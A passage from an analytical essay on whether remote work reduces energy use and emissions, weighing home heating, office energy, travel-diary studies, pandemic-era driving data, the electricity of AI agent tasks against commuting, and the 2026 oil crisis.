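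The English heating estimates may also be too high. Shi and colleagues assumed that an on-site worker's home needs no heating between nine and five, which is wrong if someone else is at home or nobody turns the thermostat down. *Does telecommuting save energy?* (O'Brien and Yazdani Aliabadi, 2020) cites a finding that only a third of teleworkers are alone at home while they work. In the Canadian simulations, a hybrid worker's presence added 0.56 kilograms per remote day, averaged over the year. The English figure for heating a whole home to 20 degrees for two extra hours works out at about 2 kilograms.

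Shi and colleagues suspect that England's poor housing helps explain why their estimates exceed earlier ones. The Canadian study's simulations suggest otherwise, because working from home changed energy use less in poorly performing homes than in homes built to the current code. I would not put much weight on either explanation until someone has metered real homes.

### Half-empty offices

Most of an office building's energy use does not depend on how many people are in it. O'Brien and Yazdani Aliabadi cite evidence that an empty building can use half or more of the energy that a full one does. In ten private offices from an earlier study by O'Brien, plugged-in equipment used 75 per cent of its energy while nobody was there. Tao and colleagues calculated that if attendance falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the footprint of each person who still comes in can double.

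Shi and colleagues give the example of a British building with 575 workstations. When remote work cut the use of the space from 85 to 60 per cent, the building's annual energy use fell by about a tenth, from 969 to 874 megawatt-hours, a saving of 165 kilowatt-hours per worker. They estimate that each worker would use 261 to 1,600 kilowatt-hours more at home.

A calculation can easily overstate the savings from remote work if it assigns each worker an equal share of the office's emissions and removes that share when she works from home. It then uses average rather than marginal emissions, a distinction also made for power plants. Her absence saves a little electricity immediately, and much more only if her employer gives up space.

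Employers can reduce office emissions by having staff share desks. Tao and colleagues found that sharing seats in a fully attended building cut emissions by 28 per cent. If a remote worker keeps a dedicated desk, the saving in office energy is minimal, Fengqi You told Rutgers. Firms also give up less space than they could. O'Brien and Yazdani Aliabadi mention a company where staff worked at home four days a week, which in theory could have freed 80 per cent of the space but freed only 25 per cent. The office savings in the Canadian table are forecasts, based on the government's assumptions about how many buildings it would give up.

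### Reviews of earlier calculations

Hook, Court and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of the energy and climate impacts of teleworking*, tried to collect all studies since 1995 on how remote work affects energy use. They searched two databases, which returned 11,626 references, and removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. They kept only English-language studies with their own quantitative results on energy use or a proxy for it, such as distance driven. Of the remaining 39 studies, 26 found that remote work saved energy, 5 found that it increased energy use, 3 found little change and 5 were unclear.

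The estimates for distance driven ranged from a 20 per cent cut to a 3.9 per cent rise. Estimated cuts in energy use ranged from 0.01 to 15 per cent, and cuts in carbon dioxide emissions from 0.1 to 80 per cent. These estimates measure different things. The 80 per cent cut applies to people who work at home all week, while the 0.01 per cent cut is a share of national energy use at a time when few Americans worked remotely.

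The energy range also looks more favourable than the evidence behind it, because it excludes the five studies that found an increase, which measured distance instead. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* nonetheless presents the range as a possible input for projections based on a widely used set of climate scenarios.

Hook and colleagues graded each study's methods. Going by their list, 8 of the 15 studies they rated good found a saving, compared with 11 of the 14 they rated poor. All five studies that found an increase were rated good. Scope mattered as much as quality. Of the 19 studies that looked only at commuting, 15 found a saving and none found an increase, while 5 of the 12 that also covered other travel found an increase. No study covered commuting, other travel, home and office together. The grades are the reviewers' own judgement, and 39 studies is a small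 sample to divide this way, but the effect of scope is what one would expect from Mokhtarian's argument about narrow studies. In the final version of the review, Hook and colleagues concluded that savings across the economy are typically modest and in many circumstances could be absent or negative.

O'Brien and Yazdani Aliabadi noticed the same pattern and examined the methods more closely. One earlier tabulation of nine studies put the extra energy used at home at anywhere from 0.1 to 20.5 kilowatt-hours a day. The low estimates mostly covered a computer and a lamp. Some researchers had estimated heating by reversing the savings expected from programmable thermostats, although later work showed that many owners never program them. Analysts often assumed that office energy use falls in proportion to floor space or attendance. No study had metered homes in detail or tracked travel except by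 asking people about it.

They concluded that the data and methods were generally inadequate to say whether remote work saves energy. O'Brien's later work for the Canadian government tried to do better by covering homes, offices, travel and the internet at once, but it still relied on simulated homes and people's recollections of their trips.

O'Brien and Yazdani Aliabadi found almost nothing in the remote-work literature on IT, the least studied part of a remote worker's footprint, and published estimates of the energy needed to send a gigabyte of data differed by four orders of magnitude. They expected IT to matter least, but thought its share might grow as work used more data.

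### A day of AI use against a day's commute

The internet figure from Sepanta and colleagues covers little more than the data sent during calls. They assumed one gigabyte per hour of video and 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, so the two and a half hours of video calls in a typical office day use about 0.15 kilowatt-hours. A single coding agent task uses about the same amount of electricity, by Bahi's central estimate.

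The driver who lives ten miles from her office emits 6.4 kilograms a day driving to and from work, at the Canadian average of 0.2 kilograms per kilometre. The table compares this with the emissions from different amounts of AI use, at the US average carbon intensity used earlier. The engineer whose use Vartziotis and colleagues logged averaged about fifteen agent tasks a day, assuming a five-day work week.

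| A day's AI use | Kilowatt-hours | Kilograms of carbon dioxide | Share of the car commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short chatbot questions | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.04 per cent |
| The same, plus one agent task | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1 per cent |
| 15 agent tasks, Bahi's central value | 2.3 | 0.9 | 14 per cent |
| 15 agent tasks, counting all rereading | 5.0 | 1.9 | 30 per cent |
| 100 agent tasks, Bahi's central value | 15 | 5.8 | 90 per cent |

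The finding that IT adds little to a remote worker's footprint still holds for someone who only asks a chatbot questions, but not for someone who uses agents all day. That person's AI use emits up to 1.9 kilograms a day, about as much as an on-site worker's daily share of emissions from the office in Ottawa, and probably more than the extra heating in a Canadian home.

Emissions from a remote worker's AI use remain well below those from commuting. In the Canadian diaries, travel emitted 7.3 to 7.9 kilograms on an office day and 2.0 to 2.2 on a hybrid worker's remote day, so staying at home saves about 5.5 kilograms. At Bahi's central value for emissions per task, about 95 agent tasks would cancel that saving. Few people could type that many requests in a day, but a programmer who leaves several agents running might reach that number.

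These figures are rough. Counting only the text the agent writes would put fifteen tasks at under 0.1 kilograms. The table also leaves out the emissions from making chips, cars and petrol. The comparison depends on the car, too. An electric car that uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre needs 6.4 kilowatt-hours for the same commute, not much more than the 5 kilowatt-hours in the fourth row.

A more basic difficulty is that the engineer would use the same agents at the office, so AI's emissions cancel out in a comparison between a home day and an office day, however large they are. Tao and colleagues asked whether remote work changes IT emissions, and their answer may well still hold once workers use agents. But that is a separate question from whether AI's emissions are small compared with those of the travel that AI itself prevents.

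Suppose 100 office workers each give agents fifteen tasks a day. At the central value, this computing emits 87 kilograms. Each worker who stays at home that day because of AI saves 5.5 kilograms of travel emissions, so 16 would have to do so to offset the computing emissions, or 35 by the higher energy estimate. If all 100 were light users with one agent task each, one or two would be enough. AI can therefore reduce net emissions for one worker who avoids a commute while increasing them for the whole office.

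Worldwide, about 80 million people would each have to give up one more commuting day a week because of AI to offset Xie and colleagues' 20.4 million tonnes for 2024, at 5.5 kilograms saved per day. Offsetting the 68.7 million tonnes projected for 2030 would take about 270 million people. These estimates are based on Canadian travel habits and exclude extra heating and any driving by other people on the emptier roads.

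### AI compared with a human writer

AI might also reduce emissions by doing work in place of people. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) compares systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney with human writers and illustrators. It estimates that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page of text and 310 to 2,900 times less per image.

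The ratios are so large mainly because the calculation assigns the writer a share of a person's whole yearly footprint for the time the page takes. Someone who causes 15 tonnes a year is counted as causing 1.7 kilograms an hour, whether she is writing or asleep. Treating those emissions as avoided when AI writes the page repeats the mistake about the empty desk, because she still eats, heats her home and drives, and may spend the free hour on something that emits more than writing does.

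When the preprint drew attention in 2023, VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* reported a debate among AI researchers that showed how hard it is to account for interactions between climate, society and technology. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out rebound effects and worker displacement, and that AI cannot replace people in every task.

"If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck," Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023), his university, but he thinks the fair comparison is with a human collaborator. That may be right when AI writes a page that someone would otherwise have paid a writer to produce, but the word processor is the better comparison for an office worker who asks AI to polish her own e-mails.

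A stricter comparison would count only the emissions that stop when the person stops writing. Shi and colleagues assume that a laptop draws about 50 watts, which emits 19 grams of carbon dioxide an hour at the average carbon intensity of US electricity. A short chatbot answer emits 0.13 grams, so saving one minute of laptop time more than offsets it. An agent task emits 58 grams, so it would have to save about three hours of laptop time to break even, and the worker would have to switch the laptop off for those hours.

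## What travel diaries show about remote workers

Much of the disagreement between the footprint calculations comes from travel, and counting skipped commutes does not resolve it. The Brussels Times' *Teleworking saves Belgium 32 million kilometres of daily commuting* reports a government survey in which remote work cut Belgian commuting by 32 million kilometres a day, 14 million of them by car. That figure leaves out any other trips people made on the days they worked from home. *Travel Trends Policy Brief* (Polzin, Batur and Pendyala, 2025) reports that commuting accounted for only about 28 per cent of the distance US households drove before the pandemic.

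For England's National Travel Survey, interviewers ask people about their homes and jobs, including how often they work from home, and each household records its trips in a travel diary for seven days. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2024* (2025) reports that 16,980 people took part fully that year, with a response rate of 32 per cent. Because the survey covers whole households, researchers can also check whether a remote worker's partner or children travel more.

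Recording a full week matters because remote workers' travel varies from day to day. *Telework and the day-to-day variability of travel behaviour* (Motte-Baumvol, Schwanen and Bonin, 2024) found that remote workers commute 20 per cent less on Fridays and make more non-work trips, especially in the afternoon and evening. Surveys in France and many other European countries ask only about a "typical day", as the French research institute Forum Vies Mobiles points out, so they miss these differences.

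### English remote workers before the pandemic

Caldarola and Sorrell (2022), in *Do teleworkers travel less?*, used the English diaries from 2005 to 2019, which cover about 3.6 million trips by 269,000 people. They compared remote workers with people who did not work remotely, controlling for differences such as income, occupation and region. Remote work was still unusual, with 4.7 per cent of the sample working at home once or twice a week and 1.3 per cent three or more times, according to a shorter article by Sorrell (2022) with the same title. The table compares each group with people who did not work remotely. Most of its figures come from the University of Sussex's *New research casts doubt on environmental benefits of hybrid working* (2022).

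| | At home once or twice a week | At home three or more times a week |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from home to work | 7.6 miles longer | 4.2 miles longer |
| Commuting trips | 14.9 per cent fewer | 25.3 per cent fewer |
| Weekly commuting distance | 8 miles more (10.9 per cent) | 14.7 miles less (20 per cent) |
| Weekly non-work distance | 9 miles more (12.9 per cent) | about 5 miles more |
| Commuting and non-work distance together | about 12 per cent more | about 7 per cent less |

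The 5 miles and the 12 per cent are derived from the other figures, which imply that people who did not work remotely commuted about 73 miles a week and travelled about 70 for non-work purposes. Other trips therefore offset about a third of the commuting saving among people who worked at home most. The larger group, who worked at home once or twice a week, did not commute any less. Per thousand people in the sample, this group travelled about 800 extra miles a week, while those at home more often saved about 130. The net increase averages less than a mile a week per person, which fits Sorrell's conclusion that remote work made little or no difference to travel demand in England.

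Caldarola and Sorrell call three days a week a tipping point. The survey data are too coarse to show that, because the top answer, "3 or more times a week", covers both people who still go in twice a week and people who never do. Someone at home exactly three days might save less than 7 per cent. On the other hand, three full days at home should remove 60 per cent of a five-day commuter's trips, but people in this group made only a quarter fewer. Many of them presumably still went to the office on days when they worked part of the day or the evening at home.

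Kappler, Colaço and colleagues (2025) reviewed 85 studies in *Will Telework Reduce Travel?* and found that people who work at home for the whole day tend to make fewer trips, while part-day remote work may increase travel. More than 90 per cent of the studies did not separate whole-day from part-day remote work. The general pattern also appears outside England. In *Teleworking and Travel Purposes*, Belloc, Gimenez-Nadal and Molina (2024) describe a Swiss study using 2015 data in which full-time remote workers travelled 37 per cent less than other people and hybrid workers 21.5 per cent more.

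The tipping point also leaves out business travel. Most English remote workers covered more distance on business than other people did, and Caldarola and Sorrell could not say why. The way the survey classifies trips may partly explain the difference. *Telecommuting and Other Trips*, an analysis of the English diaries from 2009 to 2016, explains that the survey counts all work journeys by people with no usual workplace as business travel. In that analysis, 58 per cent of remote workers had a usual workplace, compared with 86 per cent of other workers.

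Households with a remote worker travelled 22 miles (15.9 per cent) more per week in total than households without one. Sorrell suggests that other members may use the car while the remote worker is at home. But an older British study by the transport laboratory TRL found that remote workers' cars mostly stayed unused on the days they worked at home, because the other drivers in the household had their own cars. The extra travel also included 8.6 miles by public transport, as well as 8.4 by car, and an available car does not explain the train and bus journeys. Perhaps households with a remote worker lived farther from the places they needed to go.

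The emissions from extra trips also depend on how people travel. Of the 9 extra non-work miles among people at home once or twice a week, only 4.4 were by car. At the Canadian average of 0.2 kilograms per kilometre used earlier, those 4.4 miles emit about 1.4 kilograms a week, while skipping one round trip by car to a workplace ten miles away saves 6.4. In *Telecommuting and Other Trips*, frequent remote workers were also twice as likely as others to take the train when they did commute, and an extra passenger on a train that runs anyway adds very little to emissions.

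### Moving farther from work

In the earlier example of a hybrid worker, moving from ten miles away to nearly seventeen cancelled the saving from two remote days a week. More generally, someone who switches from commuting five days a week to working k full days at home makes 5 − k round trips instead of five. Her weekly commuting distance therefore rises if her new home is more than 5/(5 − k) times as far from work as her old one.

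| Remote days out of five | Break-even distance, as a multiple of the old commute | Break-even for a ten-mile commute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 12.5 miles |
| 2 | 1.67 | 16.7 miles |
| 3 | 2.5 | 25 miles |
| 4 | 5 | 50 miles |

Extra non-work trips lower the break-even distance. If the two-day remote worker makes 9 more miles of these trips a week, it falls from 16.7 miles to about 15. *What might working from home mean for the geography of work* (Sweet and Scott, 2023) cites simulations of urban economies in which remote workers live up to 75 per cent farther from their jobs. A commute 75 per cent longer would raise weekly commuting distance by 5 per cent for someone with two remote days a week, but someone with three would still commute 30 per cent less than before.

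This assumes that remote work caused the move. If she already lived far out and started working at home to escape the drive, each full remote day saves a long commute, and only her other trips can offset that saving. Simply comparing remote and on-site workers can't show which case applies, because remote workers live farther away in both.

Caldarola and Sorrell (2024) tried to separate cause from effect in the same English diaries using path analysis, which fits several equations at once to estimate how one thing affects another both directly and through intermediate steps. They concluded that remote work causes people to live farther from their workplaces, not the reverse. The analysis again showed that people saved travel only if they worked at home three or more days a week.

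Six years earlier, de Abreu e Silva and Melo (2018), in *Home telework, travel behavior, and land-use patterns*, had used the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted three versions of their model to data on 10,516 workers in British single-worker households, from the surveys for 2005 to 2012. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the version in which long commutes lead to remote work scored 452.8. The version in which remote work leads to long commutes scored 458.8, and one with effects in both directions scored 453.7. They chose the first, partly because earlier research supported it, but acknowledged that the measures of fit were "not fully conclusive".

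Neither analysis can settle the question, because each household keeps its diary for only one week and the data don't follow the same person before and after a move. Studies that ask people about their history mostly suggest that the long commute comes first. De Abreu e Silva and Melo cite a study of 200 Californian state employees, by Ory and Mokhtarian, in which people who moved farther from work tended to start working remotely only afterwards. *The effect of remote work on urban transportation emissions* (2025) cites another study, in which 20 per cent of decisions to work remotely led to a move and the other 80 per cent followed from where people already lived. In Sweet and Scott's own survey of 2,580 workers in and around Toronto in autumn 2021, remote work was not significantly linked to living farther from work.

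If the 20 per cent figure is roughly right, moving house is unlikely to erase the saving. Suppose ten people with ten-mile commutes start working at home two full days a week, and two of them move. The eight who stay save a total of 320 miles a week, so the two movers would each have to live about 43 miles from the office to cancel that saving. But more people may move later, and a 2021 survey would not have counted them.

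Self-selection is another reason to doubt that remote work explains the longer distances. In de Abreu e Silva and Melo's averages, before any statistical controls, people who worked at home once or twice a week travelled 268 miles a week, compared with 153 for those who almost never did. But people who worked at home only once or twice a year travelled 250. A day or two at home a year cannot add almost a hundred miles to an ordinary week, so most of the gap must come from differences in who can work at home, what jobs they have and where they live. Caldarola and Sorrell control for income and occupation, which should remove some of this effect, but they acknowledge that unobserved differences may remain and that they have not shown cause and effect.

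### Shops, schools and gyms

*Telecommuting and Other Trips* argues that the distance to work gets too much attention. Among the 54,048 workers in its sample, those who worked at home at least once a week made 19 trips a week and the others made 19.9, not counting short walks. The remote workers made about half as many commuting trips but more trips of most other kinds, including 0.6 more to take children or others somewhere and 0.4 more for leisure. The two groups made about as many food shopping trips. People seem to make a similar number of trips wherever they work. If so, emissions depend largely on whether the school, the gym and the shops are close enough to walk to.

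The analysis counts trips without their length or mode, so it cannot show that local services matter more than the commute. In Caldarola and Sorrell's figures, people who work from home once or twice a week travel 8 extra miles for commuting and 9 for non-work trips, so the two matter about equally. The argument for local services gets stronger as remote days increase. If someone who goes in once a week moves ten miles farther from the office, she adds 20 miles of commuting a week, but if her new home is five miles closer to a gym she visits four times a week, she saves 40.

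Cause and effect are uncertain here too. Parents may work at home because they have to do the school run, in which case they would have made those trips anyway.

### Whether the pattern has changed since the pandemic

Sorrell warned that the old pattern might not last, because the people who took up remote work in the pandemic were more varied and more likely to stay at home three or more days a week. Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable to remote work. Belloc and colleagues used British time diaries from March 2023, covering 758 working days of 675 people. People who did all their paid work at home that day spent 61 fewer minutes travelling than people who worked elsewhere. They also spent 11 fewer minutes on non-work travel, although this difference was not significant among women.

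This is less of a reversal than it appears, because Caldarola and Sorrell compare people's whole weeks, whereas Belloc and colleagues compare days. In a comparison of days, a hybrid worker with a long commute raises the average for days worked away from home, which makes her remote days look better. A shopping trip she postpones to Saturday also isn't counted, since the sample includes only working days.

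Studies that follow the same people over time avoid part of this problem, because each person serves as their own comparison. Belloc and colleagues summarise one such study by Obeid and colleagues, which used American data from January 2020 to December 2021. In it, a day of remote work was associated with one extra non-commuting trip but less distance travelled overall. SSTI's *Workers offset their commute travel when working from home* (2024), apparently describing the same study, reports that the extra trip is typically new rather than moved from another time. This offsetting effect grew once vaccines were available, so data from early in the pandemic probably overstate the saving.

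Other American results conflict. *Working from Home and Vehicle Miles Traveled* (Rafiq, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also found that remote work reduces driving overall. But SSTI's *Remote work could increase driving and transportation emissions* (2022) describes a study in which remote workers' other trips increased by more than their work trips fell. That study compared different groups of people, and the result depended on where they lived. In cities, people who had to commute travelled least, but in rural areas people who worked at home did.

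*The post pandemic hybrid work environment and its impacts* (2025) gives preliminary results from a week-long diary in Canada. Regular hybrid workers made more trips than people who worked mainly at home, and people who worked remotely on more days generally made fewer trips and travelled less distance. This resembles the English pattern. *Changes and their effects on working and daily life time use allocation* (Aoki, Hiramatsu and Hanaki, 2025) cites a national survey in Japan in which remote workers went out more than other people, especially for leisure, but the paper gives no distances.

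*Telecommuting most likely increases travel* (Link, 2024) describes a review in which studies designed to test cause and effect tended to find that remote work increased travel. A review of 85 studies by Kappler and colleagues only partly supports this. In that review, 32 studies found that remote work reduced travel, 16 found an increase and 37 found no clear effect. Only 17 of the studies controlled for self-selection, and the review's percentages imply that six of those found less travel, six found more and five found no clear effect. Of the other 68, 26 found less travel and 10 found more. The apparent reduction in travel therefore mostly disappears in the studies that controlled for self-selection, but those studies do not show that remote work usually increases travel.

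Chen and González (2026), in *Hybrid Work and the Restructuring of Urban Mobility in U.S. Cities*, reach a more pessimistic result for 15 American metropolitan areas. They estimate that daily driving rose by 5.2 kilometres per person between autumn 2019 and autumn 2024, even though the share of people working at home rose from about 5 to 20 per cent. People made more but shorter car trips, and some of the increase in driving came from people switching from public transport. These figures come from a travel model built partly on phone and vehicle location data, and they cover everyone, not just remote workers.

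The size of the increase is hard to believe. It amounts to 13 to 26 per cent of a starting level of 20 to 40 kilometres a day. *Post COVID travel patterns for policy calibration* (2026), from California's transport department, puts total driving only 1 to 2 per cent above 2019, both in the state and nationally. It also reports that the 2022 national travel survey found fewer and longer trips, whereas Chen and González found more and shorter ones. They object that surveys miss short trips and that the 2022 survey changed its methods, so its results can't be compared with earlier ones.

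Travel diaries from England show that, across the population, extra trips have not replaced all the missing commutes. People travelled an average of 6,082 miles in 2024, 6 per cent less than in 2019, according to the Department for Transport's *National Travel Survey England 2024 Main Results*. Commuting trips were down 21 per cent and shopping trips 8 per cent, according to Highways Magazine's *National transport survey commuting feels long covid effect*. Remote work may not explain the whole drop in distance, because the average had already been declining gradually since the early 2000s, according to the Department for Transport's *NTS 2025*.

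## Mass remote work in the pandemic and the 2026 oil crisis

A sudden shift to remote work reduces the self-selection problem in the travel diaries. In spring 2020 whole departments began working from home, including people who lived near the office, and researchers could compare everyone's travel before and after the change, only a few weeks apart.

The size of the shift helps too. When tens of millions of people stay home at once, national driving totals include any extra driving by their families and by other drivers who take their place on the road. Traffic counts cannot show these effects when only a few people work remotely.

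The pandemic was still a flawed experiment, because the people who began working from home were not a random sample. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Americans working mainly from home rose by about 25 percentage points among the best-paid quarter of workers but only 6 points among the worst-paid quarter, according to GAO's *Telework and Changing Travel Patterns* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Shops, schools and restaurants also closed in the same weeks as offices, and many people avoided crowds long afterwards.

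### One per cent fewer people on site, one per cent less driving

In Nature Cities, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the pandemic to estimate how remote work affects travel in the United States. They compared changes in travel with changes in on-site work from April 2020 to October 2022 in 48 states, the District of Columbia and 217 metropolitan areas. Data on miles driven came from federal traffic records, data on transit trips from a national database, and data on on-site work from Google's location data and a monthly survey of working arrangements. For each 1 per cent fall in the number of on-site workers, driving fell by 0.99 per cent and transit use by 2.26 per cent.

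This method compares changes over time in different places, so lasting differences between them, such as how spread out their cities are, matter less. If on-site work fell by 10 per cent more in one state than in another, and driving also fell by about 10 per cent more, remote work is a plausible cause. But a state that closed its offices usually closed its restaurants as well, and it is hard to separate their effects on driving.

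From these estimates, Zheng and colleagues calculated that having 10 per cent fewer on-site workers than before the pandemic would cut carbon dioxide emissions from vehicles by 191.8 million tonnes a year. That is more than the IEA's figure for all the world's data centres. Transit agencies would also lose 2.4 billion trips and $3.7 billion in fares a year, Dizikes reported for MIT in *Has remote work changed how people travel in the US?*

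(The University of Florida's *Remote work cuts car travel and emissions, but hurts public transit ridership* describes the same scenario as a 10 per cent increase in remote workers, which is a much smaller change. In 2019, 5.7 per cent of Americans worked mainly from home. Ten per cent more of them would have been about half a percentage point of the workforce, whereas 10 per cent fewer on-site workers is 9.4 points.)

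The estimate for driving is hard to reconcile with commuting's 28 per cent share of household driving before the pandemic. If 10 per cent of on-site workers stop commuting and nothing else changes, household driving should fall by about 2.8 per cent, not 9.9. Remote workers may have had longer commutes than average, but even if theirs were 50 per cent longer, the fall would be only 4.2 per cent. The rest would have to come from shopping, leisure, school runs and freight. Zheng gave a reason to doubt that remote work reduces those trips when she explained to the University of Florida why transit use fell faster than driving: "Those activities may not necessarily disappear when people work from home."

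The estimate most likely includes other effects of the pandemic. Location data can show that someone is absent from their workplace, but not why. A waiter who lost his job in April 2020, for example, stopped commuting and probably shopped less, but not because of remote work. The survey of working arrangements may have corrected for some of this.

The transit figure has a similar problem. Even if every transit trip were a commute, 1 per cent fewer on-site workers would mean 1 per cent fewer trips, unless the people who began working from home had used transit more than other workers. Office workers in big cities often do, which could explain part of the gap. Fear of infection on trains could explain another part. The lost transit trips did little to cut emissions while the trains kept running.

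Zheng argues that lockdowns did not produce the result, because the effect hardly changed between early 2020 and late 2022, by which time many people could choose where to work. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but places where people were slow to return to the office may also have been slow to return to cinemas and restaurants. The result is also a national average, and the effect varied widely between states. According to Zheng, a given change in remote work reduced driving in New York state by only about a quarter as much as in Texas, presumably because so many New Yorkers had been commuting by train.

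The extrapolation to 191.8 million tonnes adds another error. That figure is 10 per cent of 1,918 million tonnes, which the University of Florida describes as the emissions of the transportation sector. The sector includes aircraft and ships, and motor vehicles account for only a little over 80 per cent of its emissions, according to a figure that Chen and González cite. It also includes lorries, whose trips remote work does not replace. If only the avoided commutes were counted, the saving would be at most 2.8 per cent of 1,918 million tonnes, or 54 million.

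*The effect of remote work on urban transportation emissions* reports an even stronger link. Shen and colleagues at MIT, including one of Zheng's co-authors, compared 141 American metropolitan areas. In 2021, each additional percentage point of people working from home was associated with 0.17 kilograms less carbon dioxide from transport per resident per day, a difference of 1.8 per cent. They found no significant link in the 2019 data. The average share working from home rose from 5.5 per cent in 2019 to 15.2 per cent in 2021, so their result implies a cut of about 17 per cent in transport emissions, far more than the commutes avoided by the additional home workers could account for.

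There are two likely reasons for this. First, Shen and colleagues compared different cities at one moment, so self-selection could be a problem among cities as well. They controlled for public transport use and car ownership, but San Jose differs from Cleveland in many other ways besides the share of people working at home. Second, their emissions data may be inaccurate, because the database estimates daily traffic partly from a congestion index. Remote work lets people drive outside the rush hour, which would reduce congestion, and so the estimated emissions, even if they drove just as far.

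### Driving and transit use up to 2026

If remote work cut driving one for one, the effect should still be visible. The share of Americans working mainly from home fell from its peak of 17.9 per cent in 2021 to 13.3 per cent in 2024, still more than twice the 2019 level. Yet driving had recovered to 3.28 trillion vehicle miles in 2024, compared with 3.26 trillion in 2019, according to GAO. The total rose another 0.9 per cent in 2025, to 3.32 trillion, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends*.

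Remote work may still have saved something despite these totals, because driving might have grown more without it. The share of the workforce working on site fell by about 8 per cent between 2019 and 2024. The table shows how much driving would have had to grow over those five years without the extra remote work, under different assumptions about its effect on driving.

| Assumed effect of remote work | Cut in driving by 2024 | Growth in driving since 2019 without it |
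|---|---|---|
| One for one, as Zheng and colleagues estimate | 8 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Only the commutes disappear | 2 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Other driving cancels the saving | none | 0.6 per cent |

The first row requires growth of 1.8 per cent a year, twice the rate in 2025. The second requires about 0.6 per cent a year, roughly the rate of population growth. A saving of about 2 per cent fits the national figures well, but so does no saving if people would have driven slightly less per head anyway, so an effect of this size is too small to detect in a national total.

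Earlier forecasts ran into the same difficulty. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the Future of Telecommuting in the United States* (2022) used a survey of Americans' expectations to predict 15 per cent less commuting by car each week and 20 per cent fewer transit commutes than before the pandemic. By then, total driving had almost returned to its 2019 level. The paper argued that the benefits were real but might be difficult to measure in vehicle miles. That is a fair argument, since 15 per cent of commuting is only about 4 per cent of household driving, but it also means that traffic statistics could not have disproved the forecast.

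Streetsblog's *Study* (2023) describes a similar finding from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Americans travelled about as many miles by all modes of transport in autumn 2022 as in autumn 2019, although the share of work done at home had risen almost sevenfold. Adie Tomer, a co-author of the Brookings report, attributed this to a travel budget: people are used to spending a certain amount of time travelling each day, and when the commute disappears they spend that time on other trips, mostly errands. Total distance did fall in some metropolitan areas, so the budget cannot be fixed everywhere.

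GAO's survey of regional transport planners gives this explanation some support. Of the 352 planning bodies that replied, about two thirds reported that driving in their area had returned to or exceeded its 2019 level. Among those in regions with over a million people, 49 per cent reported fewer commutes and 62 per cent reported more trips for other purposes. Of the planners who saw commuting fall, 91 per cent named remote work as a factor, but only 41 per cent of those who saw other trips increase did so.

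Some of the new trips used to be part of a commute. If a father dropped his children at school on the way to the office, the whole journey counted as commuting. When he works at home, he still drives to the school and back, but the trip no longer counts as commuting. Trip counts therefore exaggerate the rebound, and distance is the better measure.

Chen and González estimate that more frequent car trips added 8.8 kilometres per person per day in 15 metropolitan areas, partly offset by shorter trips. They did not test whether remote work caused the growth in driving. Their statistical model explains it by changes in how people travel and by the layout of each city, and does not include the share of people working at home.

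The time of day when people drive has clearly changed. In large communities, 3.7 per cent fewer people drove to work in the morning rush hour in 2024 than in 2019, and Caltrans reports that congestion remained well below its old level because people spread their driving across the day. Cars burn less fuel per mile when they are not stopping and starting, so emissions may have fallen slightly even though mileage did not. GAO says only that the new pattern may have contributed to small reductions.

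Public transport's losses were larger and lasted longer. American ridership in 2025 was 81 per cent of its pre-pandemic level, with buses at 83 per cent and rail at 75, according to the *Public Transportation Ridership Update* (2026) from APTA, the industry's trade association. Remote work is only part of the reason, since GAO also heard about driver shortages and passengers' safety concerns.

Lower transit ridership can raise emissions later if it leads to service cuts. Between 2019 and 2024, fare revenue fell by 32 per cent in the largest urban areas, and 68 per cent of planners in large communities reported that transit providers had cut services. A nurse who loses her bus route because office workers stopped using it may have to buy a car. No comparison of remote and on-site workers would count her driving as an effect of remote work.

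### The oil crisis of 2026

The United States and Israel began military strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, almost stopped, and crude oil rose above $100 a barrel. About 20 million barrels a day normally pass through the strait, around 20 per cent of world consumption. IEA member countries agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, equal to twenty days of the strait's normal flow.

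In March the agency also published ten measures for using less oil, the first of which was to work from home where possible. IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) estimates that three extra remote days a week, for everyone whose job allows it, would cut the oil used by a country's cars by 2 to 6 per cent. A driver who goes from no remote days to three could cut their own use by up to 20 per cent. Lowering motorway speed limits by 10 kilometres an hour would save about as much nationally, 1 to 6 per cent.

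The agency does not show its calculation, but it is easy to get close to it. Commuting accounts for between 5 and 30 per cent of car use, depending on the region. About a third of jobs in rich countries can be done remotely, and about a fifth elsewhere. Three days are 60 per cent of a working week. For a rich country at the top of the commuting range, the saving is

0.6 × 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 per cent

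For one person, the saving is 0.6 × 0.30, or 18 per cent, close to the IEA's 20 per cent. If commuting makes up 10 per cent of car use, the national saving falls to 2 per cent. The IEA's range therefore appears to be a simple count of avoided commutes, with no allowance for extra trips or for other drivers using the emptier roads.

Even so, the IEA's estimate is far below what Zheng and colleagues' result implies. If a third of the workforce had been going in every day and switched to three remote days a week, on-site working days would fall by 20 per cent. If driving fell in proportion, it would also drop by about 20 per cent, compared with the IEA's 2 to 6 per cent. The IEA wants governments to save oil, so it has little reason to understate the effect of its first recommendation.

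Several governments took similar steps. Pakistan and the Philippines put government employees on a four-day week, Sri Lanka closed public offices on Wednesdays, and Laos, Thailand and Vietnam promoted remote work (Pacheco, *IEA urges swift cuts in oil demand*, Euronews). Denmark asked people to avoid unnecessary travel (Rogelberg, Fortune, 2026).

These orders are a limited test of remote work. The compulsory ones applied to public employees, who are a minority of workers. Some orders closed offices for a day instead of having people work from home, and a clerk in Colombo who has Wednesdays off skips a commute but may travel on her free day. Governments also introduced other measures at the same time. Pakistan cut the speed limit for cars on motorways from 120 to 100 kilometres an hour, so a fall in its petrol sales would reflect the speed limit and the price of petrol as well as the shorter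 week.

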